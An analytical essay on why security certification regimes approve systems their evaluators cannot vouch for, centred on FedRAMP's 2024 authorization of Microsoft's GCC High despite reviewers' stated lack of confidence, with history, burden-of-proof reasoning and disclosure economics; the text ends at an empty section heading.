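# Why security certification regimes approve systems their evaluators cannot vouch for

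## What a security certificate says and who issues it

A security certifier checks a product against a written security standard and formally states that the product meets it, so that buyers need not examine the product themselves. Buyers ordinarily take the certificate to mean that someone competent has examined the product and is satisfied. In the United States, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies cloud services, which are software and storage that a company runs on its own machines and that federal agencies use over the internet. On December 26, 2024, FedRAMP approved GCC High, a Microsoft suite of email and office software meant for sensitive government data. It did so although FedRAMP's own reviewers had written of a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture," according to internal documents that the investigative news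 organization ProPublica later read. The reviewers' main complaint was that Microsoft had not given them detailed enough documentation to judge the system.

### The terms, with one example

Officials, companies and journalists use "certified," "authorized" and "approved" almost interchangeably, which hides how different people do different things before a product reaches a government office. To see the differences, suppose a company sells an online payroll service, and the security standard requires payroll files to be encrypted (scrambled so that only someone with the key can read them) whenever they move between the company's servers.

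In an evaluation, an outside firm, the assessor, reads the company's design documents, captures some of the traffic between the servers, checks whether the files in it are readable, and records its findings. Certification is the formal declaration that follows. A certifier has its own reviewers check the assessor's report, then declares that the payroll service meets the standard. The certifier vouches for the service if it bases that declaration on evidence it has examined.

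Accreditation evaluates the outside firm that does the assessment, not the payroll service. Under VanRoekel's *Security Authorization of Information Systems in Cloud Computing Environments* (2011), the federal chief information officer's memo founding FedRAMP, accreditation bodies check whether a firm has the skills, expertise and quality systems to do assessments. An accredited firm can still assess the payroll service poorly.

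An authorization to operate is one agency's decision to put its own data, such as payroll, on a service and accept the risk. FedRAMP's guidance on roles limited such an authorization to that agency's own data and use. Another agency with more sensitive records could read the same assessor's report and decline to authorize the service.

Assurance is justified confidence that the payroll files are encrypted, and it can be missing even when they are. The company might encrypt every file flawlessly but keep such poor diagrams of its system that no outsider could confirm the encryption.

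Rubber-stamping would mean that the certifier would have approved the payroll service even if the assessor had captured no traffic, or had captured files that anyone could read. People seldom prove this charge, because it concerns what the certifier would have done with worse evidence. Former FedRAMP workers told ProPublica that the program had become little more than a rubber stamp after the Trump administration cut its staff and budget. The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, replied that oversight had grown stronger. FedRAMP has also reported a record number of approvals, which is consistent with either account.

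Vendors have exploited the difference between evaluation and certification. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes a card payment terminal, the Ingenico i3300, that was advertised as having passed evaluation under an international standard called the Common Criteria. A licensed laboratory had tested it, but no government body with the power to issue Common Criteria certificates had taken part. The researchers could not find out the laboratory's name or what was in its report. A criminal could steal card details and PINs from the terminal by putting a paperclip through a small hole in the case.

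### From the Ware Report to the Common Criteria

Computer security certification began with the American military. In 1967 the Defense Department's research agency convened a task force on computers that many people used at once, since such machines might let one user read another's classified files. The task force's report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), edited by its chairman, Willis Ware, defined certification as measuring, testing and evaluating how effective a system's security controls are. It distinguished design certification, before and during construction, from installation certification, before the system goes into use, and from recertification after major changes or failures. The task force wanted a team from outside the agency that would use the system, and separate from the designers and maintenance staff, to certify the design. Its members thought it virtually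 impossible to verify that a large software system was free of errors, and they did not consider certification a fully developed technique.

The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, turned this approach into graded ratings. The National Security Agency, the government's specialist in protecting classified information, carried out the evaluations. The Common Criteria later replaced the Orange Book and several other standards, and commercial laboratories took over the testing. The vendor selects and pays the laboratory, and a government body grants the certificate based on the laboratory's report.

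Murdoch and colleagues point out that all these schemes certify designs. An evaluator can follow such a scheme fully without learning how a customer has installed the product or what else runs on it. They give the example of the IBM 4758, a device in which banks kept cryptographic keys. It held the highest rating under FIPS-140, a standard for cryptographic equipment, and its hardware had layers of tamper-detecting mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. The certificate was accurate about everything it covered, but the evaluators had not examined the IBM program that ran on the device and enforced the banks' rules about who could extract keys. A flaw in that program let an attacker extract the keys without touching the hardware.

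Something similar may explain a remark about C2, one of the Orange Book's ratings, at a 2004 workshop on software certification. The National Academies' *Summary of Closing Session* quotes a panelist as recalling that "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't." This is one speaker's memory, and the summary gives no evidence for it. But C2 required fairly little, mainly that users log in individually and that the system control their access to files and record what they do. The Common Criteria profile that took over C2's requirements was meant for well-managed settings with users who were not hostile, and did not cover determined, well-funded attackers. Buyers who took C2 to mean "secure" were assuming far more than its definition included.

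### How FedRAMP approved a cloud service, 2020 to 2024

FedRAMP applied the same ideas to cloud services, a new kind of product that the government was in a hurry to buy. Under the "Cloud First" policy, agencies were to use a cloud service whenever a secure, reliable and cost-effective one existed. FedRAMP traces the policy to a December 2010 plan from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how agencies are run; others date it to 2011, when OMB published a fuller strategy. Each agency then vetted services for itself, and agencies sometimes read the same federal requirements differently. VanRoekel's memo of December 2011 set up FedRAMP to end the duplicated vetting.

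The slogan was "do once, use many times." A provider would go through the process once, and any other agency could then reuse the resulting file of evidence, the authorization package, when it made its own decision. FedRAMP's *Do Once, Use Many* (2020) reports that by May 2020 agencies had reused the packages of some 180 authorized products more than 1,500 times, or about eight times per product.

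OMB required agencies to use FedRAMP from June 2014 but did little to check that they did. In a survey for *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office, 15 of 24 large agencies said they did not always use FedRAMP when authorizing cloud services. One of them was using 90 services that had not gone through it. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) found that authorizations rose by about 60 percent between 2019 and 2023, but some agencies were still using services outside the program.

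Under the 2011 rules, which OMB replaced in July 2024, a provider could seek approval by two routes. The Joint Authorization Board, made up of the chief information officers of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA, could grant a provisional authorization for agencies to build on. Alternatively, a single agency could sponsor the service and authorize it first. The small FedRAMP staff could not keep up with demand, and many agencies chose to do their own reviews. By July 2019, the agency route accounted for 609 of the 926 authorizations, counting reuse, at the 24 agencies in GAO's survey. The Justice Department sponsored GCC High through this route.

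Under the agency route described in FedRAMP's 2020 *Agency Authorization*, a provider with a finished, working service first partnered with an agency willing to sponsor it and wrote a system security plan describing the service and its protections. The agency could then ask FedRAMP to list the service as "In Process" on the FedRAMP Marketplace, the public website where agencies look for cloud products. On its request form, FedRAMP asked for an outside assessment within six months and an expected agency authorization within twelve. It also asked for one more sign of commitment from a short list, such as a statement that the service was already in use.

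Next the provider hired an assessor. FedRAMP called these firms third-party assessment organizations, or 3PAOs, until 2026 and now calls them independent assessors. The provider froze development while the assessor tested the system. The assessor then wrote a security assessment report with its findings and a recommendation on whether FedRAMP should authorize the service. The provider replied with a plan for fixing what the assessor had found.

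The sponsoring agency then reviewed the whole package and could send it back for more work. One reason to do so, according to FedRAMP's playbook for agencies (2021), was that the assessor had failed to validate whether federal data was encrypted in storage and in transit. Once the agency accepted the risk, a senior official signed the authorization to operate. The agency could then run the service before FedRAMP had done its own review.

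The playbook described the last review as "a final set of eyes" and put it at ten business days, barring significant quality problems. FedRAMP's reviewers checked that the package gave a clear and accurate picture of the service's security and looked for weaknesses that the provider had to address before approval. They sent draft findings to the provider, the assessor and the agency, checked the corrections, and made a recommendation to FedRAMP's leadership. If the leadership agreed, the Marketplace entry changed to "Authorized," a label that FedRAMP has since replaced with "Certified." From then on the provider had to give its customer agencies monthly security reports and a yearly outside assessment, but it did not have to send the monthly reports to FedRAMP. GCC High entered the final review in April 2020 and left it more than four and a half years later.

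A provider benefited well before it was authorized, because the Marketplace showed its product to potential customers. FedRAMP (2019) put the site's traffic at over 250,000 visits a year, and ProPublica likened an "In Process" listing to free advertising. FedRAMP tried to stop providers from lingering in that category. In 2017, when 66 providers were "In Process," Cordell reported in the trade publication FedScoop that program staff would check on them every four months and remove any that had stopped pursuing authorization.

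Officials have disagreed about what the final label, "Authorized," means. OMB's *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (2024) called for an expert program able to analyze and validate providers' security claims. On that view, the label ought to mean that FedRAMP has checked the claims and found them sound. GSA later told ProPublica that FedRAMP does not judge whether a service is safe enough to use and only makes sure that agencies have the information to decide for themselves. The 2021 playbook's emphasis on an accurate package gives this narrower reading some support, and the reading would allow FedRAMP to approve a service with serious faults so long as the package disclosed them. But it does not resolve the GCC High puzzle, because the reviewers' main complaint was that the information was insufficient.

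### Medical devices and AI models

The approval process for medical devices has some of the same weak points. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants many of them 510(k) clearance, which lets a company sell a new device after showing that it is sufficiently similar to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The FDA's decision therefore depends on the predicate, and the comparison can be correct even if nobody has tested the predicate thoroughly.

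In third-party assessment of AI models, a company or public institute independent of the developer tests a model for dangerous abilities or examines the developer's safety practices, then reports what it finds. The field is young, and much of the work has depended on whatever access the developer chose to give.

An approval like GCC High's could have several causes, which call for different remedies. How did FedRAMP's staff get from "we cannot tell" to "authorized"? Should a certifier treat being unable to assess a product the same way as finding a fault in it? Can a certifier still refuse a product once agencies depend on it? Does an assessor report differently when the company being assessed is paying for the work? If every reviewer relies on the previous review, or on the product's similarity to an older one, has anyone vouched for the product? The same questions apply to AI models, for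 which we also need to know which of these problems have already appeared and which rules would keep an assessment from becoming a formality.

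## How Microsoft's GCC High was authorized without the reviewers' confidence

Most of what outsiders know about FedRAMP's decision on GCC High comes from a ProPublica investigation published on March 18, 2026. It drew on internal FedRAMP memos, logs, emails and meeting minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. The reviewers spoke anonymously, but FedRAMP's former interim director and Microsoft's main contact with the program spoke on the record. The two sides disagree more about who was at fault than about the order of events.

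### An incomplete package

Some officials at the Justice Department, GCC High's sponsor, worried about who might see court and law enforcement records once they left government-run data centers. Department rules let only US citizens work on its computer systems unless it granted a waiver, and its technology specialists believed GCC High could meet that rule. An assessor hired by Microsoft evaluated the product, and the department then did its own evaluation. In early 2020, Melinda Rogers, the deputy chief information officer, approved GCC High and soon deployed it across the department. Microsoft dates the authorization to operate to April 2020, the month the package reached FedRAMP for final review.

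GAO had been finding that agencies' reviews were sometimes poor and that FedRAMP had authorized many of the resulting packages despite missing details. A former reviewer told ProPublica that the staff had responded by examining new packages more closely, so an incomplete one was more likely to be challenged.

GCC High was also very large. *Support for FedRAMP in Microsoft 365 Government (GCC High)* (2024), a customer guide by Microsoft security architect Richard Wakeman, lists 18 Office 365 services in GCC High, from email and file storage to search and handwriting input. FedRAMP's reviewers had to understand how each one protected data, and asked Microsoft for data flow diagrams.

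A data flow diagram traces data through a system, server by server, and shows how the system protects it on each leg. FedRAMP requires encryption in transit. An email, for example, may leave an employee's laptop encrypted, but a server at the edge of the provider's network decrypts it so that a virus scanner can read it. The message then goes to one machine that stores it in a mailbox, and a copy goes to another that indexes it for search. A program may need the readable text at each stop, so the system has to encrypt the message again before sending it on. The provider could truthfully say that it encrypts email in transit and still send the message unencrypted from the scanner to the mailbox. Reviewers need to know where the system decrypts data to know which legs to check.

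Microsoft said that drawing such diagrams for every service would be too challenging, so the reviewers suggested starting with only Exchange Online, the email service. One reviewer described this to ProPublica as a litmus test that would not earn approval on its own, though a company that failed it would be far from approval. Months later Microsoft sent a white paper about its encryption strategy that left out where data is encrypted and decrypted. The reviewers then supplied a template showing the level of detail they wanted. Over the next few years, the two sides met repeatedly, and months after each meeting Microsoft returned with material that the reviewers considered incomplete or irrelevant. They never moved on from Exchange to the other services.

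### Whether Microsoft knew what to draw

John Bergin, a former Army official who became Microsoft's main contact with the government, blamed FedRAMP. He called its requests a "rock fetching exercise," in which someone keeps rejecting the rocks you bring without saying which one they want. He acknowledged that Microsoft's drawings always lacked something, but said this was because there was no standard for them. A Microsoft spokesperson added that providers had to guess how much detail to show, and that the company had found other ways to share the information.

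FedRAMP's publications give this complaint some support. FedRAMP issued its first guidance on system boundaries in May 2018, according to *Defining Your FedRAMP Authorization Boundary*, a guide by the consultancy Tevora. The guide lists instructions for data flow diagrams among the additions in a 2021 draft. That draft is dated July 13 (FedRAMP, 2021), more than a year after GCC High arrived. In undated slides for the meeting that opens an agency review, FedRAMP told providers to follow the diagram instructions in its security plan template. Other undated slides told providers to present the encryption status of all data flows. It is unclear whether Microsoft had either set in 2020.

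The encryption rule may have changed too. According to InfusionPoints' *FedRAMP in Five*, an undated post by another consultancy, FedRAMP once wanted encryption for traffic crossing a system's outer boundary and for some important streams inside it, but later wanted it for all internal traffic that could support it. A provider following the older interpretation would have had far less to map. If the change came during Microsoft's review, the company faced a stricter standard than the one it started with, though neither Bergin nor Microsoft's spokesperson made that argument to ProPublica.

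Still, the lack of a standard is a better explanation for a poor first attempt than for three years of poor attempts. The reviewers had given Microsoft a template, and FedRAMP had published draft instructions by the summer of 2021. Members of the FedRAMP team also said that Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of detail.

Two people who had worked on Microsoft's cloud services for federal customers gave ProPublica another explanation, that the company's own engineers had struggled for years to map its products. People familiar with the technology traced the difficulty to decades-old code that Microsoft had reused in its cloud. One FedRAMP reviewer called the result a "pile of spaghetti pies" and compared the data's route to traveling from Washington to New York by bus, ferry and airplane rather than by direct train, with a chance of hijacking at every change. Tony Sager, a former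 National Security Agency computer scientist who had worked with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, said that the latter two had built their systems from the ground up.

Microsoft rejected the word "spaghetti." Its spokesperson said the company runs one of the broadest platforms in the world and has to modernize it while millions of customers depend on it, so disentangling and isolating systems is continuous work. This reasonably explains how the complexity arose. It also makes it more likely that Microsoft was unable, rather than unwilling, to produce the diagrams, a problem that a better template would not have solved.

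### What the assessors told FedRAMP in private

Two assessors examined GCC High for Microsoft, first Coalfire and then its replacement, Kratos. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that in 2020 both firms privately warned the program that it was, in the reviewer's words, "difficult to impossible" to get what they needed from Microsoft for a sufficient assessment.

The assessors used a back channel that FedRAMP had encouraged. Because the company under assessment hires and pays the assessor, FedRAMP invited assessors to tell its reviewers in confidence about problems they were unwilling to raise with the client or put in an official report. People who worked with the program said the channel revealed weaknesses the government might otherwise never have heard about, but they also acknowledged that needing such a channel undermined the idea of an independent assessor.

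Kratos denies the reviewer's account. Its spokesperson said the firm would never sign off on a product it could not fully vet, and that Microsoft had submitted every diagram FedRAMP required. The spokesperson also described the firm's discussions with FedRAMP as collaboration, not back-channeling. Coalfire declined to answer questions. Microsoft said it knew of no back channel and that its openness with the assessors would have made one unnecessary.

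The claim about the warnings therefore rests on one unnamed reviewer. FedRAMP's dissatisfaction with Kratos is better established, though it doesn't show what Kratos had said in private. FedRAMP thought the firm should push Microsoft harder and placed it on a corrective action plan, which can lead to the loss of accreditation. Kratos confirmed the plan, disagreed with it, and gave some of its assessors extra training in response.

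GSA did not answer ProPublica's questions about the back channel. It said that assessors should record such a problem as a formal finding, which gives the provider a chance to fix it. A formal finding also appears in the report that other agencies read. If the reviewer's account is right, those agencies got a more favorable assessment than FedRAMP did. Wakeman told customers in 2024 that Kratos had successfully assessed the package.

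### FedRAMP ends the review

Two espionage campaigns took place during the long review. In one of them, in 2020, Russian hackers stole data from several federal agencies, including the Justice Department. They did so partly by exploiting a weakness in a Microsoft product that the company had declined to fix despite an engineer's warnings. Lisa Monaco, the deputy attorney general, responded in 2021 by promising to use the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, to pursue contractors that failed to follow required cybersecurity standards. Former members of the FedRAMP team noticed no change in how Microsoft dealt with them afterward.

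The next attack did change the review. News broke in the summer of 2023 that Chinese hackers had broken into GCC, a cheaper counterpart to GCC High, and stolen emails from the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, among others. FedRAMP had authorized GCC years before. Chris DeRusha, the White House's chief information security officer, called Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, for a briefing. Conrad told ProPublica he came away believing that he had to hold Microsoft to the same standards as everyone else, that the White House would back him if he stood firm, and that FedRAMP would take the blame if hackers got into a service it had authorized. DeRusha confirmed this account of the call.

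In October 2023 Conrad wrote to Microsoft that FedRAMP was ending the engagement and that the company would have to start again if it wanted an authorization. He said his staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 "technical deep dive" sessions with Microsoft but still lacked the data flow diagrams. The 480 hours amount to twelve weeks of full-time work for one person, spread over three and a half years. That is well beyond the ten business days in FedRAMP's playbook, but not a large effort for a product with so many parts.

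A reviewer explained the decision to the Justice Department in a meeting whose minutes ProPublica read. The reviewer said the team had asked Microsoft for nothing more than it asked of other providers, and had found a problem every time it managed to examine a part of the product that had been opaque to it. "We can't even quantify the unknowns," the reviewer said. The team had some reason to expect more problems in the parts it could not see, but it could not tell how many there were or how serious they were.

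### The Justice Department takes Microsoft's side

Microsoft was furious. Starting over would have suggested to customers that something was wrong with GCC High. Customers were already asking about the delay in an online forum for government technology workers, where Wakeman told them that the government had been "dragging their feet." A Justice Department official told ProPublica that Bergin, meanwhile, complained about the effect on sales and urged the department to "throw around our weight."

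In December 2023 the parties met at GSA's headquarters in Washington. Rogers, by then the Justice Department's chief information officer, sat beside Bergin and across from Conrad. Soon after a FedRAMP reviewer began presenting slides, Bergin interrupted to say that the department and the assessor had already reviewed GCC High and that FedRAMP "should essentially just accept" their findings. Two attendees said that Rogers backed him and criticized FedRAMP's work, which shocked the program's staff. Microsoft, which now employs Rogers, said she maintains that FedRAMP's approach was misguided and improperly dismissed the department's extensive evaluations.

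Bergin did not dispute the account of the meeting. He told ProPublica that judging the security of cloud products was the assessors' job, and that FedRAMP, which decides who can be an assessor, should have taken its complaints to Kratos. He has a point that FedRAMP is responsible for the firms it recognizes. But his argument would have left the final reviewers with almost nothing to do, and OMB's July 2024 memo soon contradicted it by listing encryption schemes among the things FedRAMP had to validate itself.

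Rogers and her colleagues had their own reasons to want an approval. She had won praise for modernizing the department's technology, and without FedRAMP's authorization she would have been the official answerable for any serious hack. The department could not easily stop using the product, and it believed the cloud was an improvement on its old data centers. That may well have been true even if nobody could map GCC High.

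By 2024 several more agencies were using GCC High, including, according to Wakeman, the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the Treasury. Boeing and other defense contractors had adopted it too. Pentagon rules allowed contractors to keep certain sensitive but unclassified information with a cloud provider that FedRAMP had authorized, or with one that could demonstrate "equivalency." Wakeman advertised GCC High as equivalent. He described the Pentagon's test as all the work that leads to an authorization "minus the FedRAMP PMO's review." That review, conducted by FedRAMP's program office, was the one step that had gone badly for GCC High.

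In an April 2024 post, last updated that July, Wakeman told customers that Microsoft was working with FedRAMP on any "outstanding administrative concerns." He did not mention that Conrad had ended the engagement in October 2023, or that the concerns were about encryption. He did offer customers the assessor's report, the security plan and other evidence if they signed a nondisclosure agreement. In another Microsoft post, *Got a FedRAMP Equivalency Body of Evidence?*, Salmon (2024) told contractors to expect assessors to request such evidence for any provider that FedRAMP had not authorized.

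Some contractors began to fear that using GCC High violated compliance rules and put their contracts at risk, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about the stalemate. Rogers kept pressing FedRAMP to "get this thing over the line," according to former GSA and FedRAMP employees. Eric Mill, then GSA's executive director for cloud strategy and a co-author of the OMB memo, told ProPublica that the Justice Department was too sympathetic to Microsoft's claims. Congress was impatient with FedRAMP for other reasons. In a September 2024 letter to GSA, the House Oversight Committee (2024) complained that providers seeking approval by another route had waited nearly a year for clear guidance.

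### The second review and the authorization

FedRAMP hired a permanent director, Pete Waterman, in the summer of 2024. Within about a month, he restarted the GCC High review with a new team, which set aside the argument over diagrams and tried to examine evidence from Microsoft directly. This was sensible, because new reviewers using other evidence might have reached a different conclusion if the old team had simply been too attached to one kind of document.

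The review team's leader complained of "getting stiff-armed" by Microsoft. His reviewers got through only two services, Exchange Online and Teams, Microsoft's chat and video-meeting program. In those they found problems with how Microsoft routinely scanned for known weaknesses and how promptly it fixed them. In a summary of its findings, which ProPublica read, the team called these issues fundamental to risk management. It wrote that these issues and the poor documentation limited its understanding of the system and impaired anyone's ability to make informed decisions about the risk. In the same summary, the team reported a lack of confidence in assessing GCC High's overall security.

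In its headline, which also appears on its *Zero Trust* series page, ProPublica says federal experts called Microsoft's cloud "a pile of shit." In the article, the team member applies that phrase to "the package," meaning the file of evidence. The difference matters because the team's formal conclusion was about its own confidence. But the reviewers' complaints went beyond paperwork, since the scanning and repair problems were faults in how Microsoft ran the service.

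When ProPublica read the findings to Bergin, he called them "pretty damning" and said such language would generally go with a rejection. Microsoft's spokesperson said the company had never received this feedback from FedRAMP. If so, FedRAMP reached its harshest written judgment without giving Microsoft a chance to respond.

The summary nonetheless recommended approval. The team wrote that refusing would affect multiple agencies that already used GCC High, and it judged an authorization with continuing oversight to be a "better value." This reason would have applied equally to a worse package, unless the reviewers had found something alarming enough to make agencies leave. FedRAMP had granted conditional authorizations before, but people in the program considered it unusual to grant one when the reviewers saw trouble both in the parts they had examined and in the much larger part they had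 not.

In a cover report attached to the authorization of December 26, 2024, FedRAMP described the package's deficiencies and stated that the product carried unknown risks, according to people familiar with the report. FedRAMP also urged agencies to review the package carefully and take their questions to Microsoft, as its own reviewers had been doing for more than four years.

### Microsoft's defense

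Microsoft replied the day the investigation appeared. In a post titled *Built on Trust*, Lorimer (2026), the corporate vice president responsible for Office 365 engineering, called the reporting flawed and the review comprehensive and exhaustive. He wrote that Microsoft had supplied extensive technical material and that long exchanges with reviewers are normal for a large and changing service. The authorization came with plans of action and milestones, which list unresolved weaknesses and dates for fixing them. Lorimer wrote that these plans are standard practice because authorization depends on continuous monitoring and is never a one-time verdict.

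Lorimer is right that open items are common, but "exhaustive" is hard to reconcile with a final review that covered two services, and he does not mention the data flow diagrams or the reviewers' written findings. A list of weaknesses to fix also cannot include those that nobody has been able to look for. He noted that agency chief information officers can get Microsoft's complete package through FedRAMP and judge it for themselves, but FedRAMP's reviewers had that package when they said they could not judge it.

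Nobody has shown that GCC High as a whole is insecure, and there is no public evidence that its authorization led to a breach. In 2023, Chinese hackers broke into GCC, a different product, more than a year before FedRAMP approved GCC High. The Washington Examiner's *Biden officials who backed Microsoft software breached by China* (2026) treats the two as a single product.

In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers based in China to maintain government cloud systems, and that the US personnel with security clearances who supervised them often lacked the skill to follow the work. GCC High had the same arrangement, despite the citizenship rule that had led the Justice Department to choose the product. A Microsoft spokesperson acknowledged that the security plan it gave the department did not mention foreign engineers, but said Microsoft had told department officials about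 them before 2020. A Justice Department employee said officials learned of the arrangement from the news. Microsoft has since stopped using China-based engineers on government systems.

### Oversight after the authorization

A conditional authorization depends on someone checking that the conditions are met. Microsoft says it has met them and stayed within FedRAMP's performance requirements, but FedRAMP has few people left to verify this. The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, made the program an early target. By March 2026, according to ProPublica, FedRAMP had roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. The program says it operates with "an absolute minimum of support staff," and its director has said the remaining employees are entirely focused on delivering authorizations at a record pace.

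GSA did not answer ProPublica's written questions about GCC High, but said in general terms that FedRAMP had undergone significant reforms since 2020. GSA's view is that FedRAMP does not judge whether a service is secure enough, which leaves most of the checking to the agencies. GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026) examined how four agencies supervised two cloud systems each, and found that they fully carried out continuous monitoring for only three of the eight. Some agencies did not always review the monitoring reports from providers. The sample was too small to represent the whole government, and GAO withheld the systems' names, so it is unclear whether GCC High was among them.

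Rogers and Monaco, both former Justice Department officials, now work for Microsoft. The company hired Rogers in 2025, and Monaco became its president of global affairs after leaving government in January of that year. Microsoft told the Washington Examiner that there was "absolutely no connection" between the hirings and any involvement the two may have had with the authorization, and that it follows all the rules on employing former officials, including recusal rules. It told ProPublica that Monaco does not work on federal contracts. There is no public evidence of an improper arrangement. Rogers argued for the authorization in person, but ProPublica reported no role for Monaco in it.

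The Justice Department would also bring any fraud case against a provider or assessor that had lied to FedRAMP. In December 2025 it announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee on charges of misleading agencies about a cloud platform's security and hiding its deficiencies from assessors, and she has pleaded not guilty. No such case against Microsoft or anyone else involved with GCC High is publicly known. Geoffrey Cain, policy director of the Tech Integrity Project, told the Examiner that the department had a structural conflict of interest because it had promoted the product it might have to investigate.

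ProPublica's earlier reporting on the China-based engineers led to a Pentagon investigation and, in December 2025, to a law against using such engineers in Pentagon systems. The GCC High story has had no comparable result. None of the official consequences that ProPublica lists on the series page for its Microsoft coverage concerns the authorization. As of early December 2026, nearly nine months after the story appeared, no inspector general, congressional committee or court is publicly known to have opened an inquiry into the authorization.

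## The difference between finding a fault and being unable to assess

When Brian Conrad ended FedRAMP's review of GCC High in October 2023, he wrote to Microsoft that "we still lack visibility into the security gaps," according to ProPublica. The sentence combines two different complaints, that the product has faults and that FedRAMP could not see enough to tell whether it does.

An assessor's evidence can support a finding that a system meets a requirement, support a finding that it does not, or be too limited to support either. Suppose a standard requires the payroll service to encrypt traffic between its servers. If the assessor captures traffic on every connection and all of it is unreadable, the assessor is satisfied that the service complies. If a capture contains a readable file, the assessor has found a fault. If the company allows captures on only two connections and cannot say how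 many others exist, the assessor cannot tell from unreadable traffic on those two whether the service complies.

In *Positioning Verification in the Context of Software/System Certification*, Bender, Maibaum and colleagues (2011) distinguish adequacy, or whether there is enough evidence, from whether the evidence is trustworthy and whether the evaluator reasons from it correctly. A reviewer could trust everything Microsoft sent, draw only sound conclusions from it, and still not have enough evidence.

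*Can Certification Be Made More Scientific?* (Rushby, 2006) defines certification as a judgment that rests on documented evidence and a valid argument that the system is safe or secure enough for its intended use. Under that definition, an evaluator who cannot tell whether a system is secure enough has no basis for certifying it. Rushby also mocks a common substitute for such evidence: "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried." Both sides of the GCC High dispute did some of this. FedRAMP counted its hours and meetings, and Microsoft called the review exhaustive, but neither is evidence of whether the data was encrypted.

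### The burden of proof

When a certifier can only pass or fail a product and cannot tell whether it meets the standard, the burden of proof decides the result. Missing evidence leads to refusal if the provider must show that the product meets the standard, but to approval if the certifier must show a reason to refuse. The only other choice is to delay the decision, as FedRAMP did with GCC High for three and a half years.

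FedRAMP then applied both rules to the same product. In 2023 Conrad treated the missing diagrams as enough reason to stop and make Microsoft start over. In December 2024 the diagrams were still missing and a new team had found faults in both services it examined, but the team recommended approval because refusing would affect agencies. The evidence against Microsoft had grown stronger, yet the burden of proof had moved to those who wanted to refuse approval.

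There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the provider. It built the system, can usually produce the evidence more cheaply than anyone else, and earns the revenue from approval. But a strict rule also rejects sound products whose makers keep poor records, and agencies may then keep using older, less secure systems. How much harm these rejections do depends on how often products with missing documents are actually faulty.

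### What a missing document is worth as evidence

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 cloud services apply for approval and 100 of them have a serious encryption flaw. Reviewers ask each provider for a data flow diagram. Providers supply a satisfactory diagram for 80 percent of the sound services but only 20 percent of the flawed ones, because drawing an honest diagram tends to expose the flaw. Then 180 sound services and 80 flawed ones lack a satisfactory diagram. Of those 260, 31 percent are flawed, compared with 10 percent of all applicants.

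This result depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how often the diagram is missing when there is a flaw divided by how often it is missing when there isn't. Here it is 80 percent divided by 20 percent, or 4. Multiplying the starting odds of a flaw, 1 to 9, by this ratio gives odds of 4 to 9, which is the same 31 percent probability.

Now suppose the applicants are all large, old products that even their own engineers struggle to map. Only 25 percent of the sound services and 5 percent of the flawed ones come with a satisfactory diagram. The likelihood ratio for a missing diagram falls to 95 divided by 75, or about 1.3. Of the 770 services without a satisfactory diagram, 95 are flawed. That is 12 percent, compared with 10 percent of all applicants, so the reviewer learns almost nothing from a missing diagram.

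This helps Microsoft's defense up to a point. If its products were hard to map for reasons unrelated to security, the missing diagrams were weak evidence of a flaw. The fact that Amazon and Google supplied diagrams supports the first set of numbers, but the age of Microsoft's code supports the second.

However, the second example also shows why a reviewer might refuse a product without suspecting that it is flawed. Of the 230 old services that come with a satisfactory diagram, only 5 are flawed, or about 2 percent. A certifier that accepts a risk of up to 5 percent could approve those 230 but would have to refuse the rest because they lack that evidence. A provider cannot overcome such a refusal by pointing out that nobody has found a flaw.

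Whether 12 percent is too high depends on what each mistake costs. If refusing a service costs agencies $1 million in delay and disruption, and approving a flawed one costs them more than about $8 million on average, refusal is cheaper. The certifier could also keep looking, which takes time but might show whether the service is flawed.

Bender and colleagues would give missing documents more weight than this arithmetic does. They argue that certification should cover the requirements, specifications and design descriptions along with the code, and they compare software without those documents to a building without a blueprint. On that view, an unmapped system has a fault however good its encryption is. The argument goes too far if the buyer only wants to know whether email is leaking today. It is more persuasive over the life of a product, because engineers who cannot trace where data goes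 will struggle to find every place that needs repair after an attack.

### When silence is bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a stronger conclusion about withheld evidence. They considered a seller who knows how good its product is and can prove it for free. The seller may stay silent but cannot fake the proof. They showed that skeptical buyers should then assume the worst of any seller who stays silent.

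Suppose products range evenly in value from 0 to 100 and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If no seller proved their product's value, buyers would pay 50, so sellers whose products are worth more than 50 would do better by proving it. Once they did, the remaining products would be worth 25 on average, and sellers whose products are worth more than 25 would have the same reason to prove it. This repeats until only the seller of the worst product has nothing to gain from proof.

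Later economists, including Robert Verrecchia in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), showed that this reasoning fails when proof costs money. If proof costs 10 in the same example, a seller whose product is worth 20 gains nothing by proving it. The seller would net 10, which is what buyers pay for an unproven product, since those now range in value from 0 to 20 and average 10. If proof costs 40, every seller whose product is worth less than 80 stays silent. Buyers then can't tell the good products from the terrible ones among those left unproven, and they would be wrong to assume the worst.

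An unclear format has a similar effect. Suppose proof again costs 10, but reviewers recognize good proof only half the time because nobody has settled what it should look like, and buyers cannot tell a rejected seller from a silent one. Sellers risk paying for nothing, so the threshold below which they keep quiet rises from 20 to about 63. This is the strongest argument for Bergin's complaint that Microsoft had no drawing standard to follow, at least until FedRAMP supplied a template.

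The 1981 argument also applies only if the seller knows the answer and buyers penalize silence. Neither condition clearly holds for GCC High. Microsoft may have had no diagrams to withhold, and customers kept adopting GCC High without them, so the company lost less by not producing them than a seller in the economists' example would have. Its failure to produce them is therefore poor evidence that it was hiding a flaw.

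### What two faulty services reveal about the rest

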